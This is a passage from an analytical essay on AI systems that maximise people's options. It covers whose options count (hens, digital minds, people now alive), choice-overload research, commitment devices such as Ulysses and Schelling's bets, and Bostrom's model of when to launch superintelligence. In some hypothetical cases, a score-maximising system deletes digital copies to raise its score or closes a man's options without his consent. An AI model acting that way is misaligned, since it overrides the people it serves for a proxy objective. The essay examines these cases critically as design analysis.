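Adding animals to the list would not necessarily help them, because the formulas measure the ability to attain goals. The system needs a list of goals for a hen and a prediction of how she would act if she had each one. She can reach the food, the perch or the dust bath, but she can't plan a career or save for old age. In a sum of bits, she might contribute 3 and a person 10. The score also leaves out pain, as in the case of the tortured prisoner. Pain usually lowers a person's score somewhat because it interferes with their plans, but a hen has few plans to interfere with. Two hens who can reach the same places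 score the same even if one has a broken bone that hurts all day.

P would give animals far too much weight by most people's standards. Suppose a village has 1,000 people with 10 bits each and 5,000 hens with 1 bit each, and ξ = 1. The people add about 1 to the sum inside the formula, and the hens add 2,500. If the system could give each hen 4 options instead of 2 by cutting every villager from 1,024 options to 2, the villagers' part of the sum would rise to 500, but the hens' part would fall to 1,250. The total would fall, so the system would make the trade. With a plain sum of bits it would refuse, because the villagers would lose 9,000 bits and the hens would gain only 5,000.

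Designers might count each animal for less than one person. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) observes that this seems to conflict with the ideals of impartiality and equal consideration, and that it may not reduce the numbers enough. The paper counts only mammals that have lived since the extinction that ended the age of dinosaurs, treats them all as mice, and weights each one by its lifespan and the number of neurons in its cortex. The weighted total is still over a thousand times the present human population. Nearly all of those animals are dead, so no system could help them, but the calculation shows that small weights can add up to a large total when there are enough animals.

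The philosopher Martha Nussbaum starts from what an animal needs to live the life characteristic of its kind. Her list of central capabilities for people includes bodily health, emotions, play and the company of others, and in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) she extended the approach to animals. On this view, a pig can have a claim without having long-term plans, and an injury counts as a loss of bodily health whatever the pig was trying to do. Nussbaum also asks whether each animal has enough, instead of adding up the interests of all animals, so 5,000 hens could not outweigh the village by number alone.

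A system built on Nussbaum's view would close most factory farms, which would remove options that billions of people use every day. It would also have to decide which capabilities deserve protection, because when a tiger kills its prey, the prey loses every option it had. Nussbaum doesn't think killing is worth protecting in itself, and mentions a zoo that gave its tiger a heavy ball on a rope to attack instead. Her view is openly a theory of what is good for tigers. Many people would share parts of it, but farmers, hunters and Jains would disagree about the rest.

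Somebody else has to draw up any such list, because the animals can't. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who faithfully serve ants and each tell the story in a short memoir. He intends it as an analogy for a superintelligence that serves people, and takes no position on how we should treat animals.

In one memoir, the humans treat the ant hill as sacred and never change it. They colonise other planets to defend the ants from disease and meteorites, while the ants stay on Earth and never learn what a planet is. The ants' existing options are safe, but Conitzer asks whether they might have liked to live elsewhere, even in slightly different hills. In another memoir, a "Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences" debates what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It has humans send some ants on spaceships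 at nearly the speed of light so those ants can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand space travel would be quite different from ants.

A nature reserve is something like the sacred ant hill, and Nussbaum's account of what a pig needs is something like the council. If a system defines options by what a being can understand and choose, it may preserve only a narrow range of them. If it includes options the being could never conceive of, it has to guess which ones are worth having. People would be in the ants' position if the system could bring about futures we can't imagine.

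The ability to plan is also a risky reason to give people more weight than hens, since a superintelligence might outplan people by more than people outplan hens. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) mention Shelly Kagan's view that an interest matters more when it belongs to a being with higher moral status, which depends partly on the being's psychological capacities. Kagan thinks a being could have a higher status than humans, though some philosophers disagree.

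### Digital minds and copies

Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds, computer programs that might be conscious or have interests of their own, could have very strong claims on resources. The simplest reason is that anyone with enough hardware can copy a program almost at once, while a person takes decades to raise. Digital minds would probably also need fewer resources to maintain. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, that would be a powerful argument for giving it to the digital minds when energy is scarce. They might also think thousands of times faster than we do, so designers would have to decide whether a discount factor applies to each calendar year or to each year as the mind experiences it.

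Some critics think that Shulman and Bostrom run two ideas together. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* separates one mind outweighing a person from many minds outweighing people by their numbers. This distinction matters a great deal for option scores. Bits are logarithmic, so a single mind with a million times as many options as a person has only about 30 bits to the person's 10. P gives such a mind almost no weight. Neither rule offers much protection against large numbers:

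- On a sum of bits, a company that ran 80 billion copies with 10 bits each would give them ten times as much weight as all 8 billion people.
- On P with ξ = 1, the copies with the fewest options count most. About 7.8 million copies with no options at all would add as much to the sum as 8 billion people with 10 bits each. Giving one of those copies a single choice between two things would improve the score as much as doubling the options of 1,024 people.

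Whoever makes copies could therefore control what the system does. They would make copies with many options if the system maximised a sum of options, or helpless copies that wait for its assistance if it maximised P. A system that maximised P would try to prevent the copying, because each copy lowers the score. If it failed, it would have to help the copies or delete them, and deleting them would improve the score unless the model still counted them.

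The problem of telling options apart also applies to option holders. Shulman and Bostrom note that it is unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the same one. If a thousand identical copies count as one holder, their maker can give each a slightly different memory so that they count as a thousand. If small differences don't count, designers must decide how long two copies have to live apart before they count as separate holders.

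Another approach is to divide the original's weight among its copies. Nobody would then gain influence by copying themselves, but a copy with a thousandth of the original's weight might suffer as much as the original did. Parents don't lose half their claims when they have a child, and anyone who thinks copies are full persons would see the rule as a caste system. The weights could instead depend on what each party could obtain by bargaining. Shulman and Bostrom think this would keep digital minds from dominating but comes perilously close to "might makes right".

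Equal weights also cause a problem with very simple agents. Shulman and Bostrom warn that rules which give every agent's preferences an equal say may treat a thermostat like a complex mind. Heitzig and Potham's formula would do the same if the thermostat were on the list. A thermostat can turn the heating on or off, so it has 1 bit, and P would give it 512 times as much weight as a person with 10 bits.

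Leaving out every digital mind would prevent all of this, but it would assume an answer to the unsettled question of whether any of them have moral status. If some do, a system that treated them as equipment could delete billions of them. Shulman and Bostrom warn of a moral catastrophe if people ignore the interests of such minds, but also think that respecting those interests naively might be a disaster for humanity. A rule that counted only biological humans would also affect some people directly, because it would treat copying their mind onto a computer in order to live there as death.

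Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids the state's public bodies to recognise an AI system, animal, plant or lake as a legal person. Legal personhood is a narrower matter than moral status, since companies have it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue for giving capable AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue, because a system that profits from trading with people has less reason to fight them. Their argument applies even if the systems feel nothing, so these rights would protect some options for AI systems without treating them as beings whose options matter in themselves.

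Whether to create digital minds at all depends on the same dispute as whether to have more children. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* says the answer is probably yes if adding happy beings makes the world better, and otherwise depends on how the new beings would affect those who already exist.

### Only people now alive

The narrowest workable list contains the humans who are alive when the system starts. The best argument for it is that these people disagree with each other and need a compromise. They can say what they want and object to what the system does. Because the list can't grow, nobody can gain influence by having children or making copies. If the couple in the first example has their baby, the score changes only through the effect on the couple's own options.

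The system would still have good reason to prevent a catastrophe. In the earlier model, the break-even yearly risk for a weapon that adds a single option was about 1.4 in a million. If the system counts only people now alive and each has forty more years to live, the figure rises to about 8 in a million, slightly below Ord's estimate for nuclear war.

Supporters of the narrow list can add that animals and descendants would be safe because living people care about them. That would be convincing if the system weighted goals by how much people cared about them. But if it counts 1,024 goals equally, and one of them is "my grandchildren have a good life", making that goal impossible lowers a person's total by 0.0014 bits, the same as losing any other goal.

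The list also excludes a baby born one day after the system starts, and it will be empty in about 120 years. If designers instead add each person at birth, the system will behave inconsistently. In 2030 it would let people use up something by 2100 because nobody who would need it then was on the list, and in 2100 it would have to serve those people without it. The usual moral argument for a narrow list doesn't justify excluding people who will be born later. The Stanford entry's careful version of Parfit's idea covers everyone who "does or will exist", so it supports indifference about whether more people are born, but not indifference to the people who will be born.

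### Leaving the list open

Designers could also treat the list of whose options count as provisional. The system would consider the options of people now alive in everyday trade-offs, but avoid permanently settling who else counts. It would not let a species die out or write a permanent definition of "person" into its goals, and it would stop anyone from making billions of digital minds until people better understood whether such minds can suffer.

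This follows the reasoning of the forest owner who waits. People who don't make a billion copies this year can still make them next year, but people who do make them may not be able to undo it, because deleting the copies might be mass killing. Waiting may not help, though, because research on consciousness might not settle whether the copies are conscious.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has taken small steps of this kind. In August 2025 it allowed some of its models to end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly as a precaution in case the models have welfare, though it said it was highly uncertain whether they have moral status. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Both measures keep an option open for a system that may or may not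 be an option holder. But they require little sacrifice, so we can learn little from them about what to do when a precaution requires a large one.

Waiting already harms animals. People slaughter roughly 80 billion land animals a year, and a provisional rule would either leave farming alone, which favors those who think this is acceptable, or suspend it, which favors their opponents. Designers would also need a standard for which beings might count. Requiring only the ability to act would include thermostats, while requiring proof of consciousness might exclude everything except humans.

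Somebody must eventually revise the list of whose options count, and the choice of who votes on it can determine the result. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. A group can't vote on who belongs to it until somebody has decided who may vote. If only living humans vote, then hens, digital minds and people born in 2300 depend on their goodwill. Giving digital minds a vote as well would let whoever has made the most copies decide the outcome.

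## What it costs to keep options open

Most measures of freedom assume that an extra option never makes anyone worse off, seemingly because people can ignore options they dislike. Under Pattanaik and Xu's axioms, a longer menu always offers more freedom. Kreps's chooser, who wants options in case she changes her mind, is never worse off with one more. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, point out that most models of choice in psychology and economics share this assumption. But if extra options often make people worse off, a system that preserves as many as possible will sometimes harm the people it serves.

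### When a longer menu does worse

In a study published in 2000, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. Everyone who came to the table got a coupon for a dollar off any jam of that brand. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of them bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. In a second study, people chose from 6 or 30 chocolates. Those with 30 were less satisfied with their choice (5.5 against 6.3 on a seven-point scale), and only 12% of them accepted chocolates instead of money as payment, compared with 48% of the others.

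The jam study had 249 participants and an effect size of 0.77, and the chocolate study had 67 and an effect size of 0.88. The effect size is the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread within them. Here a positive number means the larger menu did worse, and 0.8 is usually considered large. Later researchers had trouble repeating these results. Scheibehenne ran the jam study in a German supermarket with 504 people and found an effect of 0.02. Greifeneder repeated the chocolate study with 80 people and found −0.20, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size.

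Scheibehenne and colleagues then combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. Some experiments found strong overload and others found that more choice helped, and the two roughly cancelled out. The researchers estimated that 68% of the variation in results came from real differences between the studies. Journal articles reported more overload than unpublished work, and earlier experiments reported more than later ones, as one would expect if surprising results are easier to publish.

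The effect of having more options depends heavily on the circumstances. In one of Alexander Chernev's experiments, 43 people without a clear idea of their ideal chocolate did worse with 16 chocolates than with 4 (an effect of 0.72), while 45 people who had one did somewhat better with 16 (−0.36). A larger choice of pencils did no harm when the pencils differed in only one respect (−0.12), but did a lot of harm when they differed in six (0.81). Time pressure may matter too, though the experiment suggesting this had about 20 people per condition. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports on a separate series of experiments in which choice overload mostly did not appear. Of the factors the researchers tested, only having to justify one's choice made it stronger.

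*Choice overload* (Chernev and colleagues, 2015) combined 99 results from 7,202 people and found that overload is more likely when the options are complex, the decision is difficult, or people are unsure what they want or are trying to minimise effort. After taking these conditions into account, it found a significant effect overall. The two analyses disagree less than they seem to, because an average depends on which circumstances researchers studied. Long, Sun and colleagues (2024) found overload in online shopping recommendations. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they advise retailers to be cautious about recommending more products, even though displaying them costs very little.

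These experiments are mostly about small purchases. Choosing a career or a religion has most of the features that make overload likely: the options differ in many ways, people are often unsure what they want, and their families may demand reasons. But the harm in the experiments came from facing many options at once. A shop could display 6 jams and keep the other 18 in a storeroom for anyone who asks, so overload is a reason to present options well but only a weak reason to close any. An AI system that did this would still have to choose which six to display. If it chose the most popular, people who like quince jam would have to know the shop had it before they could ask for it.

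### The best menu for someone who makes mistakes

Heitzig and Potham allow for a kind of overload when they put the ideal number of options at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β is the person's accuracy and ζ rewards reliability. A system that maximised channel capacity would instead offer as many options as possible. Their formula follows in four steps:

1. Let each of k options fulfil a different goal. The person gives a weight of e^β to the option they want and a weight of 1 to each of the others, and chooses in proportion to the weights. They therefore get what they want with probability p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).
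2. The person's power is log₂ (k × p^ζ), because the sum has one equal term for each goal.
3. Adding options raises k but lowers p. At the best size the two effects balance, which means that 1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1).
4. Solving for k gives k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With ζ = 2, the best menu has about 6 options when β is 2 and about 19 when β is 3.

| Options | Gets what they want (β = 2) | Power in bits (β = 2) | Gets what they want (β = 3) | Power in bits (β = 3) |
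|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 95% | 0.86 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 80% | 1.94 |
| 19 | 29% | 0.69 | 53% | 2.40 |
| 24 | 24% | 0.50 | 47% | 2.38 |

Under this formula, the first person is better off with 6 jams and the second with 24. Someone who would pick the right jam out of 6 about 72% of the time does equally well with either display. This fits the finding that people who already know what they want tend to benefit from larger menus.

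The formula allows far more mistakes than most people would accept. With ζ = 2, anyone facing their "best" menu gets what they want only a little more than half the time. That may be fine for jam, but a patient choosing a treatment would want a shorter list and better odds. Raising ζ to 5 would cut the second person's menu from 19 options to 5 and raise their success rate to 83%. So the designers' view of how much reliability is worth also determines how many options people see.

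The model also treats every wrong choice as equally bad, although someone who wanted strawberry jam would rather get raspberry than mustard. It leaves out the option of buying nothing, which is what the shoppers did. It assumes that all options are alike, so it cannot help a system decide which 18 jams to remove.

A system could instead make people better at choosing. Heitzig and Potham note that β may vary with the situation, which would give the system a reason to create situations where people choose more accurately. For example, sorting the jams by sweetness might do more good than removing some.

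Their system would also protect people from mistakes by checking orders before it acts. Suppose someone wants either A or B but makes a mistake one time in ten, and a discount factor of 0.99 applies to every exchange. If the system obeys at once, the person's capability for the goal is 0.891. If it asks for one confirmation and starts again when it doesn't get one, the capability rises to 0.964. Asking for two confirmations lowers it to 0.958 because the extra delay outweighs the extra safety, so the system will ask once.

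### Temptation and unwanted choices

Random slips are easier to handle than temptations, which people can often see coming. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020), a review of Côté's work on weakness of will, retells his example of Weak-Willed Willy and Resolute Regina. Every night for a week, each can complete job applications, solve logic problems, work on essays or go drinking with friends. Both would enjoy drinking most, but they have deadlines and have decided that these matter more. Regina keeps to her decision, but Willy almost never does.

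Regina and Willy have the same four options, so any measure based only on which options people have rates them as equally free. Cote thinks Willy is less free. He grades each option by the chance that the person would succeed in choosing it if they intended to, then adds up the grades. If Regina's chance is 1 for every option, she scores 4. If Willy can always go drinking but has only a 0.2 chance of managing each of the others, he scores 1.6. If a friend agrees to keep him out of the pub, Willy loses that option, but his chance of managing each of the other three rises to 0.9. He then scores 2.7, which makes him freer on Cote's measure.

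The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a different model of temptation in 2001. They give each option two numbers, u for how good the person judges it to be in advance and v for how tempting it is at the time:

value of a menu = max(u + v) − max(v)

The person picks the option with the highest u + v, and loses utility by resisting the most tempting option available. Suppose job applications have u = 10 and v = 0, while drinking has u = 4 for both Regina and Willy, with v = 3 for Regina and v = 8 for Willy.

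| Menu | Regina | Willy |
|---|---|---|
| Job applications only | 10 | 10 |
| Job applications or drinking | 7 | 4 |
| Drinking only | 4 | 4 |

Willy gives in, so having both options is no better for him than having only the pub. Regina stays at home, but the effort of resisting leaves her worse off by 3. So even someone who never gives in can be better off without an option.

Heitzig and Potham's formula can treat Willy much as Cote does, because it uses a prediction of how people would actually behave if they had each goal. With ζ = 2 and the same chances, Willy has 0.16 bits of power with the pub open and 1.28 bits with it closed. A system maximising his power would close the pub to him whether or not he asked. It would do the same to a man with identical habits who thinks evenings with friends are the best part of his life, because the formula doesn't include what either man wants. Treating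 the two men differently requires a judgement about which desires are temptations.

Some choices are unwelcome even to people with perfect self-control. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in 1982 that a new option makes a person responsible for not taking it and lets others pressure them. For example, once a prenatal test for a disability exists, relatives may blame parents who decline it. David Velleman made a similar argument about assisted dying in 1992. Without the option, a seriously ill patient stays alive by default and owes nobody an explanation. With it, she may have to justify staying alive, and refusing it doesn't restore her earlier position.

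People who want assisted dying could reply that Velleman's patient loses much less than someone who has to endure months of pain. That may be right, but counting options can't show which loss is worse, because the patient who wants the option and the patient who fears it would both gain one.

### Closing options on purpose

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he asks for release. The plan works only because the crew ignore his request to be released when he hears the song. A system that obeyed any confirmed order would untie him once he said he was sure.

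Closing an option can also change what other people do. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), described a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him and that the owner would sell for as little as $16,000. Suppose he makes a binding bet of $5,000 with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth, and once the owner sees this, the best she can do is accept $16,000. If both make such bets, there is no sale. The buyer gains by closing his own options, but he gains at the expense of the seller, who could have done the same to him if she had acted first. A system that helps people bind themselves will therefore favour whoever moves first.

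Schelling also observed that companies have a legal right to be sued. This right lets a company borrow money, because lenders know that a court will make it repay. If borrowers could always walk away from their debts, few people would lend, so the option of borrowing depends on giving up the option of not repaying. Promises, marriages and treaties work the same way. A system that kept everyone's options open at all times would take away the option of making a promise that others can rely on.

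Options can be partly closed. Since 1997, couples in Louisiana have been able to choose a "covenant marriage", which is harder to end than an ordinary one. That choice is only available because the law restricts the couple's later choices. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The exit clause probably made more states willing to join, but it also makes the treaty less reassuring to their neighbours.

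Constitutions seem to apply the same idea to whole societies. The social theorist Jon Elster compared them to Ulysses's ropes in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), since a people can protect itself in advance against its own future panics. He largely withdrew the comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). There he cited a historian's remark that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others, and thought this closer to the truth than his earlier view. The people who write a constitution usually bind their opponents and their descendants. This is a problem for MacAskill's suggestion that society can lock in a process and leave the outcome open, as the American Constitutional Convention did. No woman or enslaved person was a delegate, and the people who lived under the Constitution a century later had not agreed to it.

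### The option to have fewer options

Supporters of option preservation can reply that the ability to bind oneself is itself an option, so the system should preserve it too. This would let Ulysses have himself tied to the mast and let Louisiana keep both standard marriage and covenant marriage, which is harder to leave.

Allowing people to make lasting commitments preserves one option but removes many later ones, and a system that adds up scores over time will usually favor the later ones. Imagine that everyone has 1,024 options a year (10 bits), and that a lifelong religious vow leaves a person with 32 (5 bits). The right to take the vow adds about 0.0014 bits a year for each person who hasn't taken it, while each person who has taken it loses 5 bits a year. A system that maximizes total bits should therefore abolish the right if it expects more than about one person in 3,550 to be living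 under a vow. Designers could protect the right by giving it a large extra weight, but then the system would enforce vows even against people asking to be released.

Derek Parfit illustrated the difficulty with a young Russian nobleman who will inherit a large estate and plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals with age, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can cancel only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her. In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to cancel it. An AI system that enforced people's commitments would often face the same choice as his wife.

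Ulysses is an easier case because he wants the ropes before he hears the song and is glad of them afterwards. Designers could therefore enforce a commitment when the person would support it both before and after the period it covers. This rule works for a week of deadlines but not for a lifelong commitment, which has no "after". The nobleman's older self may be selfish, or may have learned something about land and peasants that his younger self didn't know. To choose between the two selves, his wife has to decide whether he has become worse or wiser, or whether a person's earlier decisions have authority over their later ones whatever the reason for the change.

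People disagree deeply about when commitments should bind. A Catholic who believes marriage is for life thinks the vow should hold even if both partners change. Wilhelm von Humboldt thought the law should never enforce agreements about personal relations for more than a limited time, and that either partner should be able to end a marriage simply by declaring it over. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill argued that nobody should be able to sell themselves into slavery, but that Humboldt had neglected the duties people acquire when others, especially children, have come to depend on their promises.

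An AI system could require a period of temporary commitment before it enforces a permanent one, just as the Catholic Church requires members of religious orders to spend at least three years under temporary vows before they take permanent ones. This is a reasonable compromise that would prevent many hasty commitments. But if the system refused ever to enforce permanent commitments, it would side with Humboldt, and couples who wanted a marriage that neither could leave would be unable to have one.

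### When the AI binds itself

Heitzig and Potham also prove a result about binding commitments, but in their case the AI system gives up options of its own. At the start, the system can bind itself to a complete plan for what it will do in every situation. The proof covers one perfectly rational person, who thinks the system might do anything it hasn't ruled out, and whose goals don't depend on whether it makes a commitment. It also assumes that the system always takes the action with the highest score. Under these conditions, they conclude, the system can do no better than to commit itself to the plan it would have followed anyway. The argument runs as follows:

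1. Committing to that plan changes nothing the system does. If the person behaved as before, they would attain each goal with the same probability.
2. The person now knows the plan, so they can choose their best response to it. They do at least as well on every goal.
3. The system's score rises whenever people's capabilities rise, so the commitment can't lower it.

Suppose a robot can clear snow from one of two roads while a driver is setting out, and the driver can't see which. If she guesses wrong, she gets stuck, but if the robot commits to one road in advance, she takes that road.

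This is a convincing argument that making the commitment is at least as good as making none, but it doesn't seem to show that no other commitment would be better. Suppose neither road is passable under snow, but when clear, the east road gets her to town 90% of the time and the west road always does. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the robot will clear the east road, so she plans to go east (0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, against 0.4 for going west). Without a commitment, the robot's best plan is to clear the east road, and she arrives 90% of the time. Committing to that plan doesn't change her chances. But if the robot commits to clearing the west road, she will go west and always arrive. Like Schelling's buyer, the robot does best by committing to something it wouldn't otherwise do, because the commitment changes how someone else behaves.

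A system that managed an economy couldn't explain its whole plan to anyone. Heitzig and Potham suggest that it could offer a few labelled buttons, each committing it to a different plan. To design them, the system would sort people's possible goals into as many groups as there are buttons, find the best plan for each group, move every goal to the group whose plan serves it best, and repeat until the groups and plans barely change. People with unusual goals would probably have no button that suited them well.

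A permanent commitment by a powerful system also removes people's option of changing what it does. This does no harm in the proof, which assumes that the system's model of the world is correct and its list of possible goals is complete. If the list omits something people later want, the commitment will make the omission permanent. The system could avoid most of this problem by committing to obey people's later instructions, and Heitzig and Potham expect that many of its commitments would concern how it responds to commands. But a system committed to always obeying the latest instruction could not have helped Ulysses, who needed his crew to ignore his later orders to untie him.

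## Which value systems gain from keeping options open

Ulysses trusted his judgement before hearing the Sirens more than his judgement while hearing them, so he committed himself in advance. People who expect their judgement to improve prefer to decide later. Such differences determine who benefits when a powerful AI system keeps options open, as a hypothetical rule shows.

Suppose a group can either build the future it now believes in or wait and decide later. Acting now succeeds with probability q, which is the group's confidence that its present view is right. Waiting succeeds with probability r, the chance that the later decision will be right. Since the benefits of waiting arrive later, the group multiplies them by a discount factor d. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the group should

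wait if r × d > q

With r = 0.9 and d = 0.9, waiting scores 0.81, so someone who is 60% sure of their view should wait and someone who is 90% sure should act. If d is only 0.5, waiting scores 0.45, and even someone who is 60% sure should act.

The rule doesn't mention any religion or political view. But q, r and d tend to vary with people's values, and each person judges success by their own standards:

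| Person | q | r | d | Score for acting | Score for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of her values, and cares about the distant future | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Equally unsure, with two years to live | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Sure of his faith, and expects others to abandon it | 0.95 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

The table assumes that whoever acts now gets their way, but most people wouldn't. Suppose a small religious community is 95% sure of its teaching but has only a 2% chance of controlling what a superintelligence does. If somebody settles the future today, the community's score is 0.95 × 0.02, or about 0.02. It should prefer to wait if it sees even a 5% chance that people will later come to share its view. A government that is about to control a superintelligence has much better odds of getting its way, so it may do better by acting. Keeping options open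 therefore helps people who are weak now at the expense of people who are strong now, whatever either group believes.

### People who gain

Longtermists gain most clearly, because they give great weight to the distant future and so have a d close to 1. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early statements of the idea. MacAskill imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable. He thought this was no more excessive than a person spending a few minutes choosing a career, because humanity may last for billions of years. Ord suggested reflecting for centuries or more, and for longer still before anyone settles other galaxies, since the journey would take millions of years anyway.

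People who are unsure of their values gain because their q is low. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but defended slavery because he thought some people needed slaves to live well. MacAskill expects that people today are making equally bad mistakes.

People who expect values to improve gain from keeping options open because their r is high. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the right moral view, if there is one. Stocker doubts this. He observes that in two thousand years nobody has built a state on the Classical ideal without violating Christian morality, and that even Athens and Sparta stood for incompatible goods. If he is right, a later decision could succeed by one tradition's standards and fail by another's.

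MacAskill says that if people can't agree, part of civilisation could pursue art and human flourishing while other parts pursue pure bliss, because the universe is so big. This arrangement would suit anyone who mainly wants room to live by their own values. It offers much less to someone who believes that nobody anywhere should be tortured, or that everybody needs to hear the gospel, because they care as much about what happens in another galaxy as about what happens at home.

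Some people who care about the distant future also gain little, such as those whose main aim is to prevent terrible outcomes like suffering on a huge scale. Lukas Gloor, in an article that MichaelA quotes, argues that ensuring humanity survives so that wise descendants can decide whether to settle space does little for this aim. He reasons that if wise and careful people control the future, they will already have avoided most of the bad outcomes. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where things go wrong and compassionate people never gain control, and keeping the decision open for wise descendants helps least in those cases. He accepts that the option has some value, partly because descendants will know more, but thinks other people have greatly overstated it.

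### The cost of delay

In 1963, clergymen called Martin Luther King's protests untimely, and he replied that "wait" had almost always meant "never". Stocker raises a similar complaint on behalf of everyone who would have to live through a long reflection. He points out that 10,000 years is about 500 generations, and quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who wrote after the failed revolutions of 1848 that a goal "which is infinitely remote is no goal, only a deception".

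Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates what people now alive would lose by waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared human aims could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He compares launching one to risky surgery for a fatal condition. A patient with severe heart disease may accept a real chance of dying in surgery because the disease will kill them without it.

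In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for life and live for about 1,400 more years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, it still lengthens the average life as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The first figure relies on counting 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom admits that few people would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, and his later models allow for this.

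He then lets people wait while researchers make the system safer. Let p be the risk of catastrophe today, k the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the rate afterwards. The best time to launch is

t = (1/k) × ln[p(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years from now, or at once if the result is negative. At that point, another year of safety work would save no more expected years of life than people would lose by waiting.

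Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year. The first three rows below apply Bostrom's formula to people with different life expectancies. The last row is for someone who cares only about whether humanity survives and thinks other dangers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending it each year.

| Person | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years left to live | 4 months | 48% |
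| 40 years left | 9 years | 19% |
| 60 years left | 13 years | 13% |
| Cares only about humanity's survival | 38 years | 0.9% |

The inputs are invented, but they show how far people can disagree about waiting even when they agree on every fact about the risk. If the world waited nine years, some 560 million people would die in the meantime at today's rate. If it launched after four months, a young person would face nearly four times the risk that is best for her. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found a similar gap between humanity's interests and those of individuals. A risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but people who mainly value their own survival should accept more.

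In the rule at the start of this section, impatience (a lower d) always favours acting, but in Bostrom's model it can favour waiting. Most of the extra life in that model is centuries away while the danger is immediate, so discounting the future makes people want to launch later. The effect can reverse if life after launch would also be much better, because impatient people then want the better life to begin. A comfortable person could therefore want to wait while an equally impatient but very poor person wants to launch soon.

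Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch of advanced AI, and that giving priority to the worst off would mean launching sooner than counting everyone equally. This is awkward for anyone who wants to preserve options, because Heitzig and Potham's formula gives priority to people with the fewest options, and many of them, such as the bedridden, lose the most by waiting.

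The conclusion also depends on what makes a life complete. Some people think that anyone who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years. On this view, the old have little to gain from a launch, the young could lose the years they are due, and the world should wait much longer. Bostrom rejects the view because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence against telling old people that they have had enough life, but weaker evidence about whether they would risk everyone else's life for more of it.

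Critics replied that living people care about their children and the survival of the world as well as their own lifespans. Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since the young also love their parents and grandparents. But many people want their country, their faith or humanity to continue after they and everyone they know have died, and the paper leaves out these wishes. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not argue that the stance he had analysed is the correct one, but he thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, or a "caucus" in a moral parliament.

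In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. People of the same age can therefore want opposite things if they disagree about how dangerous AI is or how much waiting would help.

### People who think they already know

Someone who is certain of the right way to live gains nothing from more time to find it. For a missionary, waiting also causes a loss much like the one Bostrom counts, since people die every day without having heard the message.

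In 1864 Pope Pius IX's Syllabus of Errors condemned the idea that it was no longer expedient for Catholicism to be the only state religion. A century later, the Second Vatican Council declared that everyone has a right to religious freedom, but said this left untouched the duty of individuals and societies towards the true religion. The Church had changed its position on coercion without treating its own truth as an open question. A Catholic who accepts the council's teaching could support an AI that protects other people's freedom to choose, because forced faith isn't worth much. But her reason would come from her religion, and she would not think that humanity needs 10,000 years to find out what is valuable.

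MacAskill wants humanity to commit, during the long reflection, only to things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as higher intelligence, a better understanding of the facts, more empathy and more time. Many religious believers would agree that these are good but think the list omits the most important thing, a right relationship with God. If people became much more intelligent and better informed but lost the habit of prayer, these believers would think the reflection was going very badly, even though it met MacAskill's standards.

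Secular people can be just as certain. An animal activist who believes factory farming is an atrocity won't accept centuries of open debate about it.

### People who want things kept for good

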